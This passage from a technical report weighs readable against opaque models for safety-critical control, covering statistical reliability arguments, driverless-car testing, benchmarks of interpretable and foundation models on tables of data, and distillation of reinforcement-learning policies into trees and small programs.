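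Their explanation starts from what reviewers do. They compare requirements, specifications and code, and by the end they expect to find no dangerous fault at all. Their work therefore gives them some confidence that the program is free of such faults, and they can express this confidence as a probability, q. A program without faults never fails. If the program does have a fault, it fails on each flight with some probability f. The chance of surviving n flights is then

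q + (1 − q) × (1 − f)ⁿ.

Suppose q is 0.99 and a faulty program would fail on average once in 1,000 flights. Over 10,000 flights, a program known to be faulty would have less than a one in 10,000 chance of completing them all without a failure. The reviewed program has a 99% chance, and this hardly changes over 10 million flights, because the first term does not contain n. A claim that a program probably never fails therefore stays reassuring however long the program is in use, unlike a claim that it rarely fails.

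Regulators also want some protection in case the reviewers are wrong, and testing can provide it. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that when engineers are already 95% confident that a system has no dangerous faults, n hours without failure make another 10n likely. Without that prior confidence, the same record would give only even odds of another n. At first, an airline might need assurance only for the 100,000 hours that its first few aircraft will fly in a year, rather than for the whole life of the fleet. That takes about 10,000 hours of testing. The first year's flying then supports a prediction for a larger fleet in the second.

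The weak point is the estimate of q. Rushby and colleagues proposed asking certifiers for their opinion on how many of 100 approved programs would ever fail because of a given kind of mistake. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false, and that users of the main industrial safety standard could not agree on what following it implied about a system's reliability. Even with a valid proof, the system can fail if a blocked pipe makes the pressure sensor read wrongly. Readable code lets engineers argue for a high q, but their argument can still be poor.

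Engineers can barely begin to make such a case for a large neural network because they cannot trace its weights to requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore warn that systems with learned components may not qualify for the tenfold bonus. The supplier then has only the record itself and the 3/n rule.

### A simple guard beside a complicated controller

Engineers can get round this by being confident about only part of the system. Littlewood and Rushby studied systems with two channels, either of which can bring the system to a safe state, in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012). The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Its main protection system ran on about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to call it flawless, and was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. A hard-wired system could also shut down the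 reactor, and it was so much simpler that engineers could plausibly argue its design was "perfect", meaning that it would never fail in a way that mattered, even if it fell short of some detailed specification.

Littlewood and Rushby prove that the whole system fails on a given demand with a probability of at most A × B, where A is the probability that the complicated channel fails on that demand and B is the probability that the simple channel contains a fault. Multiplying is valid here, although it was not for three versions that vote, because whether the simple channel contains a fault is settled once its design is finished. An emergency hard enough to defeat the complicated channel doesn't make a fault in the simple one more likely. The proof also assumes the worst about a faulty simple channel, that it fails whenever the complicated one does.

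At the plant, the network could be the complicated channel, and the old valve rule could be the simple channel that guards it. By the 3/n rule, about 3,000 representative emergencies without a failure would support a failure rate of one in 1,000 for the network. If engineers also judged that the old rule had a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, multiplying the two figures would give one in a million. The engineers could reach that figure without understanding the network, but they would need to understand the rule.

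The figure is too optimistic if something can defeat both channels at once, as the blocked pipe would. *Functional safety* courses and standards call this a common-cause failure. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter, works through a case in which engineers, under British nuclear practice, may not claim a common-cause probability below one in 100,000. Adding this to the one in a million gives about 1.1 in 100,000, ten elevenths of it from the common cause. The plant would therefore gain more from a separate pressure sensor for the old rule than from a better network. The method also requires a safe state, such as a plant shutdown, and an aircraft in mid-flight cannot simply stop.

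### Prior confidence in driverless cars

Bayesian statisticians combine a system's record with a "prior", a list of possible failure rates and how probable people thought each one was before seeing the record. Engineers rarely know enough to fill in such a list, and when they have seen few or no failures, the details they make up can decide the answer. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The engineers state only what they can defend, for example that they are 90% confident of having met their design goal. The method searches all the priors that fit this statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

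Suppose the goal is a car 100 times safer than a human driver, and the developer wants to be 95% confident, or have odds of 19 to 1, that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. In the least favourable prior, the car either just meets the goal or is very slightly worse than a human driver. A developer who is 90% confident before testing starts with odds of 9 to 1 and needs to improve them by a factor of about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles without a death. A developer who is 10% confident starts with odds of 1 to 9 and needs to improve them by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles lies between the two, though they use "confidence" in the different sense described earlier.

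A developer's 90% confidence has to come from evidence other than road testing. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. Understanding that one part of the car then reduces the testing needed by about 200 million miles. Some testing is still necessary, and no amount of driving without incidents can support a claim stricter than the design goal.

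Prior confidence also helps much less after a single death. For a stricter bound of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, the formula requires about 190 million miles from the confident developer if nobody dies, but 3.9 billion if one person does. The developer believed the car might be almost incapable of killing anyone, and a death is strong evidence against that possibility.

Updates raise a similar problem, because the testing a new version needs depends on how sure the developer is that it is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles. A developer who is certain needs no further testing, one who is 99% sure needs another 19 million miles, and one who is 80% sure needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed. Engineers may have good grounds for being 99% sure after changing one line of readable code, but that confidence is harder to justify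 after retraining a network.

Doubts about the test conditions can even make a long clean record weaker evidence. Salako and Muhammad's *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) allows for links between the outcomes of successive decisions, such as those made during weeks of fine weather. In their worst case, confidence rises with the first successes but later falls towards zero, because a very long clean run starts to look like the result of easy conditions. Salako and Zhao's *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that this decline does not happen if there is some chance that the system has no faults. Evidence about the design therefore adds to the test record and also protects its value.

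### Two controllers and their operators

So far we have considered a record with no errors. More often, both controllers make errors and the buyer compares their averages. The following invented numbers show how that comparison can mislead.

| | Readable controller | Opaque controller |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in ordinary cases | 2% | 0.5% |
| Errors in rare cases | 5% | 40% |
| Average error if 1% of cases are rare | 2.03% | 0.895% |
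| Share of errors that operators catch | 90% | 50% |
| Errors that get through | 0.203% | 0.448% |

The readable controller's average error rate is 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 5%, or 2.03%, and the same calculation gives 0.895% for the opaque one. In 10,000 decisions, the readable controller makes about 203 errors and the opaque one about 90. Operators miss 20 of the 203 and 45 of the 90, so more than twice as many errors get past them with the opaque controller, even though it makes fewer than half as many. To bring the number of missed errors down to the readable controller's level, operators would have to catch about 77% of the opaque controller's errors, since 0.895% × (1 − 0.77) is roughly 0.203%.

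The difference in catch rates has the largest effect. If operators caught 90% of both controllers' errors, only 0.09% of the opaque controller's decisions would be uncaught errors, far less than the other controller's share. The rates might differ because operators who can read a rule can see when it doesn't fit the situation, while operators of the opaque controller may have stopped checking its decisions because it is so often right. Experiments on people who supervise automated systems can test whether operators behave this way.

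At these catch rates, the opaque controller would leave more errors uncaught than the readable one even if it never made an error in a rare case. Its errors in ordinary cases alone affect 0.495% of all decisions, and operators who caught half of them would miss 0.248%, compared with 0.203% for the readable controller.

Without operators, which controller has the lower average error depends on how often rare cases occur. If r is the fraction of cases that are rare, the average errors are 2 + 3r per cent for the readable controller and 0.5 + 39.5r per cent for the opaque one. The opaque controller has the lower average error until rare cases exceed about 4.1 per cent of the total, which could happen if distribution shift made conditions that were rare in the trials more common in use.

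The table also weights all errors equally, though an error in an emergency can do more damage than one in normal running. With 1% rare cases and no operators, the opaque controller loses its lead once a rare-case error is more than about 4.2 times as harmful as an ordinary one. If the rare-case error is a burst vessel and the ordinary one is a slightly wasteful valve setting, the ratio would be in the thousands or more.

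Finally, the example assumes that operators catch the same share of errors in ordinary and rare cases. They might do well in familiar, ordinary operation and badly in an emergency. If they caught 90% of the opaque controller's errors in ordinary cases, they would still have to catch about 62% of its errors in rare cases to match the readable controller.

A buyer could easily miss this. In a trial of 1,000 cases, about ten would be rare ones, and the opaque controller would make about nine errors against the readable one's 20. Four of those nine would fall among the ten rare cases, but the buyer could see this only if the log recorded the kind of case in which each error occurred. Salako and Muhammad study a similar problem with logs that count a driving system's errors without separating false alarms from missed dangers. In one of their cases, an assessor who ignored this distinction would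 ask for only about a thousandth of the clean operation needed after a failure.

Even if the log showed that a controller had handled all ten rare cases correctly, the buyer could rule out only error rates above 26% on such cases, using the exact version of the 3/n calculation. The engineers would have to collect or simulate hundreds of rare cases to lower that limit substantially.

### Can proven performance replace understanding?

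Some philosophers argue that good enough evidence of performance makes understanding unnecessary. Alex John London applied this argument to medicine in a 2019 article, *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors often don't know why a treatment works, as with aspirin for most of its history, and the theories they do have are often incomplete or wrong. Treatments with a convincing rationale have failed in trials. London concludes that when causal knowledge is this limited, checking that a system's results are accurate can matter more than explaining how it produces them.

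Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma reached a similar conclusion in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021). They rely on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain the process. In their version, computational reliabilism, people can justifiably trust an algorithm's results based on verification and validation, robustness tests, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They don't think justified trust settles whether a doctor should act on a result, which is also an ethical question.

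These arguments are strongest when the acceptable error rate is moderate and the correct answer is soon known. A hospital can find out whether a program misreads fewer than 1% of scans by checking several hundred of its readings against a reliable second diagnosis, and no theory of how the program works would be as convincing. The argument about rationales also applies to software. Many engineers have read code, understood it and wrongly concluded that it was correct.

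The 3/n rule shows where good performance can no longer substitute for understanding the system. "Usually produces true beliefs" is a modest standard, and a controller that only usually prevents explosions isn't good enough. If the plant can tolerate one burst vessel in a million emergencies, the supplier would need about 3 million representative emergencies without a failure to prove that the network meets this target on its own. Durán and Jongsma's list also includes verification and expert knowledge, but these are stronger evidence the more engineers understand about the system. In the most demanding cases, their theory therefore depends on some of the understanding it was supposed to replace.

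Aspirin is also a less reassuring precedent than it seems. It had been on sale for about 80 years when studies in the early 1980s linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness in children recovering from viral infections. Doctors found the danger by comparing patients, without needing to know the mechanism, which supports London's argument. But they found it only after decades of very wide use. The tablets also stayed chemically the same throughout that time, whereas developers may retrain a network every few months.

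Rudin's main reply in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* is that this choice is usually unnecessary, because developers could often have built an accurate model that people can read. Patients who must choose between an accurate black box and a less accurate doctor may still sensibly choose the black box. Rudin adds that readability helps people catch mistakes in individual cases. If a clerk mistypes one of the many facts that go into a complicated criminal risk score, nobody may notice that the score is wrong, but the error is easier to see in a short list of rules. In the example of the two controllers, this would raise the readable controller's catch rate. The reply is strongest where a readable model of equal accuracy exists, and it offers little help to a patient whose only accurate option is opaque. How often patients are in that position is an empirical question.

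### Human experts are opaque too

Defenders of opaque systems often add that critics hold machines to a double standard. Nobody can inspect a surgeon's neurons, and the reasons people give for their decisions may be made up afterwards. A teenager can get a driving licence after a test of less than an hour, while Kalra and Paddock would want a machine to drive 275 million miles.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe it as widely accepted that driverless cars should be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers, because the public would not tolerate thousands of deaths a year from machines. Demonstrating a hundredfold improvement would take about 27.5 billion miles without a death, or some 1,250 years of driving for the fleet of 100 cars. Meanwhile, people would go on dying in accidents that a somewhat safer car might have prevented.

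The teenager's short test has a better justification, though. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so insurers and regulators know very precisely how often human drivers kill someone, and a new driver resembles the others in eyesight, reflexes and fear of injury. In Bayesian terms, the examiner starts with a strong prior and needs only a little more evidence. Someone examining a new neural network doesn't know which earlier networks it resembles in the ways that matter. A fault in a controller can also recur at every plant that installs it, whereas one surgeon's blind spot harms only that surgeon's patients. But developers can pool the experience of all the copies, as operators of test fleets do, and correct them together.

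The charge of a double standard is most convincing where people perform badly and their results are easy to count. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini mentioned robotic surgery as a possible case. Human surgeons were known to fail fairly often, so a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk to patients, and a trial of practical size could demonstrate the reduction. The comparison is much harder for a controller that replaces a plant's relief valve, because the valve hardly ever fails and engineers know how it works.

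## Does a readable model predict less well? Benchmarks on tables of data

Researchers have tested whether readable models predict less well than opaque ones mostly on tables of data. Each row is a case, such as a patient or a loan application, and each column holds one fact about it. A model learns from rows with known outcomes and then predicts the outcomes of new rows. Hundreds of such tables are public, so researchers can run readable and opaque methods on the same ones and compare their errors. At the chemical plant, using the maintenance log to predict which pump will fail next month would be a problem of this kind.

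### Breiman's dilemma

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman wrote in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* that "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods." He called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. Breiman had helped invent CART, a 1984 program that builds decision trees, and he gave such trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. His random forest, which combines the predictions of many trees, is more accurate, but nobody can follow how all those trees together produce a prediction.

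Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, answers that Breiman compared black boxes with weak examples of simple models. One was CART, which chooses the questions in a decision tree by rules of thumb instead of searching for the best whole tree. That search would have been impractical on computers of the time, but programs can now find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes. Breiman's other simple models were linear, and a linear model must give every extra year of age the same effect. A released prisoner's risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off, so a straight line fits it badly.

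A generalized additive model, or GAM, can follow such a curve. It gives each column a curve of its own and adds up the values it reads off:

score = f₁(age) + f₂(number of earlier arrests) + …

A person can print each curve and see, for example, what age contributes to the score, whatever the other columns contain. An Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) is a GAM that builds its curves by boosting, which adds many small corrections, each fitted to the remaining errors. It can also include terms for pairs of columns, viewable as coloured grids. In Lipton's terms an EBM is decomposable, though few people could work through all its curves by hand.

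Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scoring models at the company Fair Isaac, raised a similar objection at the time in a published comment on Breiman's paper. He reported that all his models with 27 to 36 characteristics had performed equally well on test data. His readable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights that a colleague had built from the same data. Breiman replied that this case was an exception.

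Rudin thinks readable models usually predict as well as opaque ones, partly because of her work on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York City. The data included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and records of underground equipment going back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, a linear method for yes-or-no outcomes. The city's power engineers could read the logistic model, and their comments helped Rudin's team find problems in the data, which made the predictions more accurate. Both cases were reported by people who build readable models for a living, so they show that a readable model can predict as well as an opaque one, but not how often this happens.

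### Why noise might leave room for a simple model

Rudin's general argument starts from another of Breiman's own observations, that many different models often describe the same data about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all the models f in some class for which

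L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ,

where L is the error on the training data, f* is the model in the class with the lowest error, and θ is a small margin that the analyst chooses. If the best model errs on 10% of cases and the margin is one percentage point, the set contains every model that errs on 11% or fewer. A large set is more likely to include a model that is short enough to read. Analysts can often guess that the set is large without measuring it, because several standard methods will then have about the same accuracy.

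Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, try to explain why these sets are often large. By noise they mean randomness in the outcomes. Whether a released prisoner reoffends may depend on whether he finds a job, which no column records. Suppose a model errs on a fraction e of cases, and chance then flips each outcome with probability ρ. The model is now wrong if it was wrong before and the outcome stayed the same, or if it was right before and the outcome flipped. Its error rate becomes

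e(1 − ρ) + (1 − e)ρ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e.

If noise randomly flips 20% of outcomes, a model with a 10% error rate rises to 26%, and one with a 14% error rate rises to 28.4%. The gap between them shrinks from 4 percentage points to 2.4. If the Rashomon set includes every model within 3 points of the best one, the noise brings the weaker model into it.

Noise also makes the loss vary more from case to case (in the example, the variance of the better model's error rises from 0.09 to 0.19), so a complicated model fits more chance patterns in its training data and does worse on new rows. An analyst who checks the model on held-out data will then switch to a simpler class, such as shallower trees. When Semenova and colleagues added noise to four real datasets, the tree depth that worked best on held-out data fell. They also found on 19 datasets, and proved for decision trees under certain assumptions,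 that a larger fraction of the models in a simpler class perform nearly as well as the best one, so the analyst may be able to find an even simpler model that does equally well.

The argument makes it likely, but not certain, that a simple model exists. It requires that simple functions can closely approximate complicated ones, and that the Rashomon set is large enough to contain such an approximation. It also assumes that all the rows are drawn independently from one unchanging source, so it doesn't cover distribution shift. Semenova and colleagues aimed to show that each step is reasonable in some natural setting, not to prove it for every setting. Even when a simple model exists, finding the best one can take an impractical amount of computing.

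Whether a benchmark understates the gap between models also depends on the kind of noise. If the outcomes were flipped because clerks mistyped them, the weaker model in the example is still 4 points worse at predicting what really happened, and a benchmark based on the clerks' records will understate the difference. If chance events in people's lives caused the flips, the smaller gap is real. Semenova and colleagues cite estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of the labels in real datasets are noisy, and they expect a mixture of both kinds.

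Rudin makes an exception for problems with little noise. Whether a photograph contains a chair is not a matter of chance, so models can keep improving until they rarely err. Large neural networks dominate computer vision and language for this reason, and the Rashomon argument gives no reason to expect a simple model to match them. The claim that readable models are no less accurate therefore does not apply to a controller that has to interpret camera images.

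### Tests of readable models

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) tested the claim in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*. They compared seven kinds of GAM with seven commonly used machine learning methods on 20 tables, tuning each method's settings in a total of 68,500 runs. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on this kind of data. The sample of tables is small, and three of the researchers had earlier helped develop IGANN, a neural GAM included in the comparison. But the study included strong black boxes, which larger comparisons of readable methods have left out.

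Billa and colleagues compared sixteen readable methods on 216 tables. The task was regression, or predicting a number, in 137 of the tables and classification into two categories in the other 79. The EBM and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, did best at predicting numbers, while linear models did worst. In classification, the EBM had a slight lead and the results of most other methods overlapped. These results can help a developer choose a readable method, but they can't show what the developer would gain from an opaque one, because the study didn't compare the two kinds.

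The results do bear on Rudin's explanation of Breiman's grades. One of the sixteen methods, GOSDT, searches for the best small tree, as Rudin recommends. Its trees had far fewer branches than ordinary ones but were slightly less accurate and took about a hundred times as long to train. So better optimisation made trees easier to read but did not improve their predictions. Billa and colleagues had limited ordinary trees to six levels to keep them readable, which may have narrowed the difference in size. Their results support Rudin more clearly on linear models, since methods that can fit curves did much better than methods limited to straight lines.

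Billa and colleagues also tested a form of distribution shift. For regression, they left a quarter of the range of outcomes out of the training data and tested the models on that quarter, as if a model had to predict high house prices after seeing only low and middling ones. The EBM, symbolic regression and IGANN still ranked highest, while decision trees and polynomial models fell in the ranking. These rankings don't show how much worse each method got, and because the test included no black box, it can't show whether readable models handle shift better than opaque ones.

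All of these studies decide in advance which kinds of model count as readable. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell et al., 2022) instead measured how well people understood models built for two public policy problems. Participants tried to anticipate a model's output or identify its most important input, and rated their own understanding. They sometimes understood black box models as well as the supposedly interpretable ones, and extra information about a model could confuse them. The study found no direct trade-off between accuracy and understanding, and no advantage for interpretable models. It covered only two problems, and anticipating a typical output is easier than spotting a dangerous exception. But it shows that a developer who gives up accuracy for a readable type of model may gain little understanding.

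### Foundation models for tables

Since then a new type of black box, the tabular foundation model, has taken the lead. It is a large neural network that its developers train in advance on a huge number of tables, many of them artificial. When a user gives it a new table with some of the outcomes filled in, it predicts the missing ones without further training. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a developer's report on one such model, describes a network with 220 million parameters that accepts tables of up to a million rows.

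The most careful comparison of these models with older methods is *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a public leaderboard that its organisers set up because they distrusted existing benchmarks. *TabArena* kept only 51 of the 1,053 datasets it examined from earlier studies, removing, among other things, duplicates, tables made from images, and tables with no real prediction task. Only 39 of the 300 datasets in a benchmark by Ye and colleagues met its criteria. It tried 200 randomly chosen combinations of settings for most methods, and the EBM's developers helped choose the range, so the readable method had a fair chance. Several of the organisers had developed competing models, including an earlier version of TabPFN.

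*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a report on another foundation model, includes the leaderboard from October 2026. The EBM ranked 58th of 99 entries. In the selection below, "tuned and ensembled" means that the organisers searched for good settings and then combined several versions of the method.

| Method | Type | Elo | Win rate | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Foundation model | 1,957 | 0.946 | 4.4% |
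| CatBoost, tuned and ensembled | Boosted trees | 1,400 | 0.605 | 16.7% |
| EBM, tuned and ensembled | Additive model | 1,254 | 0.449 | 20.6% |
| Random forest, tuned and ensembled | Many trees | 1,173 | 0.362 | 22.7% |
| Linear model, tuned and ensembled | Linear | 988 | 0.193 | 33.8% |

The EBM's Elo score was slightly higher than the random forest's, although their margins of error overlap. Breiman had offered the random forest, a black box, as the more accurate alternative to simple models. Rudin was right that his evidence would look different with better simple models. But the EBM scored well below the leading foundation models.

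Its score may also somewhat overstate how well readable models predict. By default, TabArena averages eight copies of a model trained on different parts of the data, and ensembling combines several such groups. When additive models predict a number, their average is still additive, so a person could in principle plot the averaged curves. When they predict probabilities, the average is no longer exactly additive. The tuned EBM without the extra ensembling had an Elo of 1,220.

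### How large is the gap?

Elo is a rating system from chess. On TabArena, each dataset serves as a set of matches in which the method with the lower error wins. If one method's rating is higher than another's by d points, its expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Ratings are relative, so the organisers fixed the score of a random forest with default settings at 1,000. A lead of 400 points corresponds to ten wins for every loss, or winning about 91% of matches. CatBoost's lead of 146 points over the EBM implies that it wins about 70% of their matches, while Kumo-Tabular's lead of 703 points implies about 98%.

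The win rate is the share of matches a method wins against all the other entries, so it depends on which methods are entered. If developers submitted ten more strong foundation models, the EBM's win rate would fall even though its predictions hadn't changed.

Neither figure accounts for the size of a win. A method with slightly less error than another on all 51 datasets would win every match and have a much higher Elo, although users might never notice the difference. Improvability does measure size. It is the percentage by which the best method's error on each dataset is lower than the given method's, averaged across the datasets. The EBM's 20.6% means that the best method on each dataset had, on average, about a fifth less error than the EBM.

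These percentages allow only a rough comparison of two methods, because averages of percentages do not combine exactly. If the best error on a dataset is 1, the EBM's average improvability corresponds to an error of 1/(1 − 0.206), or 1.26, and Kumo-Tabular's to 1/(1 − 0.044), or 1.05. Kumo-Tabular therefore has about 17% less error than the EBM. By the same calculation, CatBoost has only about 5% less error than the EBM.

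Elo can be misleading, as the separate leaderboards for regression and classification show. Kumo-Tabular leads the EBM by 1,245 points in regression and 619 in classification, but the improvability figures imply about 16% or 17% less error in both. Kumo-Tabular wins more consistently in regression, but not by much larger margins.

For yes-or-no outcomes, TabArena measures accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with the outcome than to one without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose an EBM that predicts pump failures has an AUC of 0.900, which is 0.100 short of perfect. The foundation model's shortfall would be 17% smaller, or 0.083, giving it an AUC of 0.917. In 1,000 pairs of one pump that failed and one that did not, the EBM would rank 900 correctly and the foundation model 917.

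### Does this refute the no-trade-off view?

TabArena's results contradict the strongest form of Rudin's claim, that neural networks "haven't made a dent on a multitude of noisy problems" and could not do so. The benchmark consists of the kind of real-world tables for which she expected no trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, and it excludes data generated by a fixed formula. Neural networks now lead it by a wide margin in Elo and a noticeable one in error. The older evidence still holds for the black-box models it covered. The gap of about 5% between the EBM and CatBoost is close to what Kruschel and colleagues' conclusion suggests, and many users would ignore a gap of that size.

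The Rashomon argument predicts that some simple, accurate model exists, and the EBM may not be that model, but a developer can only install a model that someone has found. The Rashomon set also depends on the best model in the comparison. Suppose the best known error is 0.100 and the margin is 0.010, so every model with an error of up to 0.110 counts as good. If a foundation model then achieves an error of 0.083, the limit falls to 0.093 and a readable model at 0.100 drops out of the set. The data are as noisy as before, but researchers had underestimated how much of the outcome a model could predict.

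Foundation models may also avoid one step of the noise argument, in which an analyst whose complicated model does badly on new rows switches to a simpler class of model. A foundation model has learned from earlier training what tables are generally like, and this can keep it from fitting noise in a small dataset even though the model remains complicated. This would explain how such a large network can do well on a few thousand noisy rows.

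Limiting Rudin's no-trade-off claim to very noisy problems is reasonable but untested. TabArena's overall results do not separate noisy tables from clean ones, so the foundation models' lead could come mainly from tables whose outcomes are fairly predictable. One reason to suspect this is that Cheng and colleagues discard artificial training tables whose outcomes are too hard to predict, and warn that their model may therefore do worse on noisy real data with weak signals. Researchers could check where the lead comes from by estimating the noise in each of the 51 tables and seeing whether the EBM's disadvantage shrinks as noise increases.

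Whether the gap matters also depends on how the model is used. A bank that scores millions of loan applications would probably pay for 17 more correct pairs in every 1,000. A plant with a dozen pump failures a year could not detect the difference in its own records. If engineers who can read the curves catch more of the model's mistakes, as in the earlier example of the two controllers, the plant might be better off with the less accurate model.

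A small lead can also disappear when conditions change. TabArena uses only tables in which a random split into training and test rows is appropriate, so it does not test distribution shift. A related benchmark, BeyondArena, includes tables in which a model must predict for a hospital it has never seen or for a later period. Prior Labs report that TabPFN-3.5 came first overall on BeyondArena, but that carefully tuned conventional neural networks did better on data from new groups, on later data and on very large tables. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched them on new groups and later periods. The conventional networks are also opaque, so their results do not favour readable models. The BeyondArena leaderboard that Cheng and colleagues published does not include the EBM, so it is unclear how a good readable model would compare under these conditions.

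### Paying in labour

Some researchers accept that readable models have a drawback but think it is mostly the extra work of developing them. Rudin conceded in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* that such models can take considerable computing and expert knowledge to build. Billa and colleagues did find that the more flexible readable methods needed ten to a hundred times as much computation to train as the simplest ones. But an hour of computing is cheap, and the larger expense is likely to be the specialist who examines the curves, asks the plant's engineers why predicted failures drop at a certain temperature, and corrects the data when the cause turns out to be a faulty thermometer.

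Foundation models have widened this difference in labour. According to Prior Labs, the strongest of them, with default settings, now outperform automated systems that spend hours tuning and combining models. A plant without a data specialist could have good predictions the same afternoon, whereas the readable alternative might take weeks. But building a readable model can also reveal mistakes in the data, like those the New York engineers found. TabArena gave this benefit little chance to appear, because its organisers had already cleaned up the tables. Cheng and colleagues warn that mislabelled or outdated examples can worsen a foundation model's predictions without any visible sign.

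Developers can use a black box to decide whether to search for a simple model. Semenova and colleagues recommended running several standard methods first, because similar results suggest that the search will succeed. A foundation model makes this test quick and more demanding. If the AUC of the plant's first EBM is within a few thousandths of the foundation model's, there is little accuracy left to gain, and the engineers can spend their time checking the EBM's curves. If the foundation model scores much higher, it is using a pattern that the EBM lacks, and the engineers can look for a missing column or a combination of readings that explains it. Some programs that search for small trees already use a black box's predictions to guide the search, which greatly reduces the computing needed.

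## Controllers compared: readable policies, lookup tables and neural networks

Researchers compare controllers by running them, usually in a simulator that awards points, called reward, for each good step. They can't use a fixed table of data because a controller's actions affect its later readings. A controller's policy is its complete rule for choosing actions. Many learned policies come from reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out actions and a training procedure adjusts its weights to increase the reward it earns.

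### Copying a network into a small program

Researchers who want a readable policy often start from an opaque one. In policy distillation, they train a small, simple policy (the student) to choose the same actions as a large network (the expert). The obvious method, behaviour cloning, is to train the student on recordings of the expert. But the student's small mistakes lead it into situations the expert never got into. For instance, a student trained only on recordings of a robot walking well has no examples of what to do when the robot stumbles.

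DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", deals with this by collecting training data while the student controls the robot. The training program records the states the student reaches, and the expert network labels each one with the action it would have taken there. The program adds these examples to the data, trains a new student on everything collected so far, and repeats the cycle. The data therefore include states the student reached through its own mistakes, along with the actions the expert would take to correct them.

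Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, used behaviour cloning, DAgger and a DAgger variant to produce about 40,000 small policies for 16 tasks. These policies were linear formulas, decision trees and very small networks. About 35,000 were for classic control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and only about 400 were for Atari games, so the total overstates the evidence on hard tasks.

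Kohler and colleagues estimated how readable these policies were without asking people to judge them. They used a program's size in bytes to approximate how hard it is to read in full, and its running time to approximate how hard it is to work out one action. They first rewrote every policy as plain Python code with each sum and comparison spelled out, because software libraries had hidden the differences between large and small policies. Trees were more readable than networks by running time, which agrees with earlier studies of users. By size, a network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters. Neither measure accounts for whether the variables mean anything to a person.

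On the classic control tasks, the small policies almost always matched the expert. On simulated robots and Atari games, they fell short on average, although some did well. The best compromise between reward and readability was a small network for landing a spacecraft and a tree for the table-tennis game Pong. No small policy reached the score that counted as solving Seaquest, a submarine game that takes 180 numbers to describe. The number of readings in a task was the strongest predictor of how readable its best policies were. The Atari policies were given the positions of objects on the screen, so they did not have to find them in the image, which is the hardest part of the task.

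The same group had more encouraging results in an earlier paper, *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024). Each question in a tree could compare two readings, such as the heights of the ball and the paddle. Trees with 64 nodes matched or beat the expert networks on six of eight Atari games, and people could edit the resulting programs by hand to correct a policy that had learned the wrong goal. But the trees could not control two of the simulated robots, the two-legged Walker2d and the one-legged Hopper.

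### Pruning, and what the average hides

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) distilled networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves (end points) and then pruned them. The average rewards before pruning were as follows.

| Task | Expert network | Distilled tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 500 | 488 |
| MountainCar (rocking a car out of a valley) | −101 | −102 |
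| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 149 | 233 |
| Swimmer (swimming robot) | 355 | 355 |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d (walking robot) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The trees did about as well as the networks on the simpler tasks and better on LunarLander, perhaps because the network had overfit. On the running robot and the walking robot, the trees earned about half as much reward as the networks. The tree controlling the walking robot was also much less consistent from one run to the next.

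Whether the tree's lower reward matters depends on the standard. Kohler and colleagues treated HalfCheetah as solved at a reward of 3,000, so a tree that earns 5,023 passes easily, even though its reward is more than 40% below the network's. A similar shortfall could be acceptable in a plant that needs only adequate control, but might not be in one that competes on efficiency. The 2024 paper reported trees that matched the expert on HalfCheetah, so part of the gap may come from the distillation method rather than a limit of trees.

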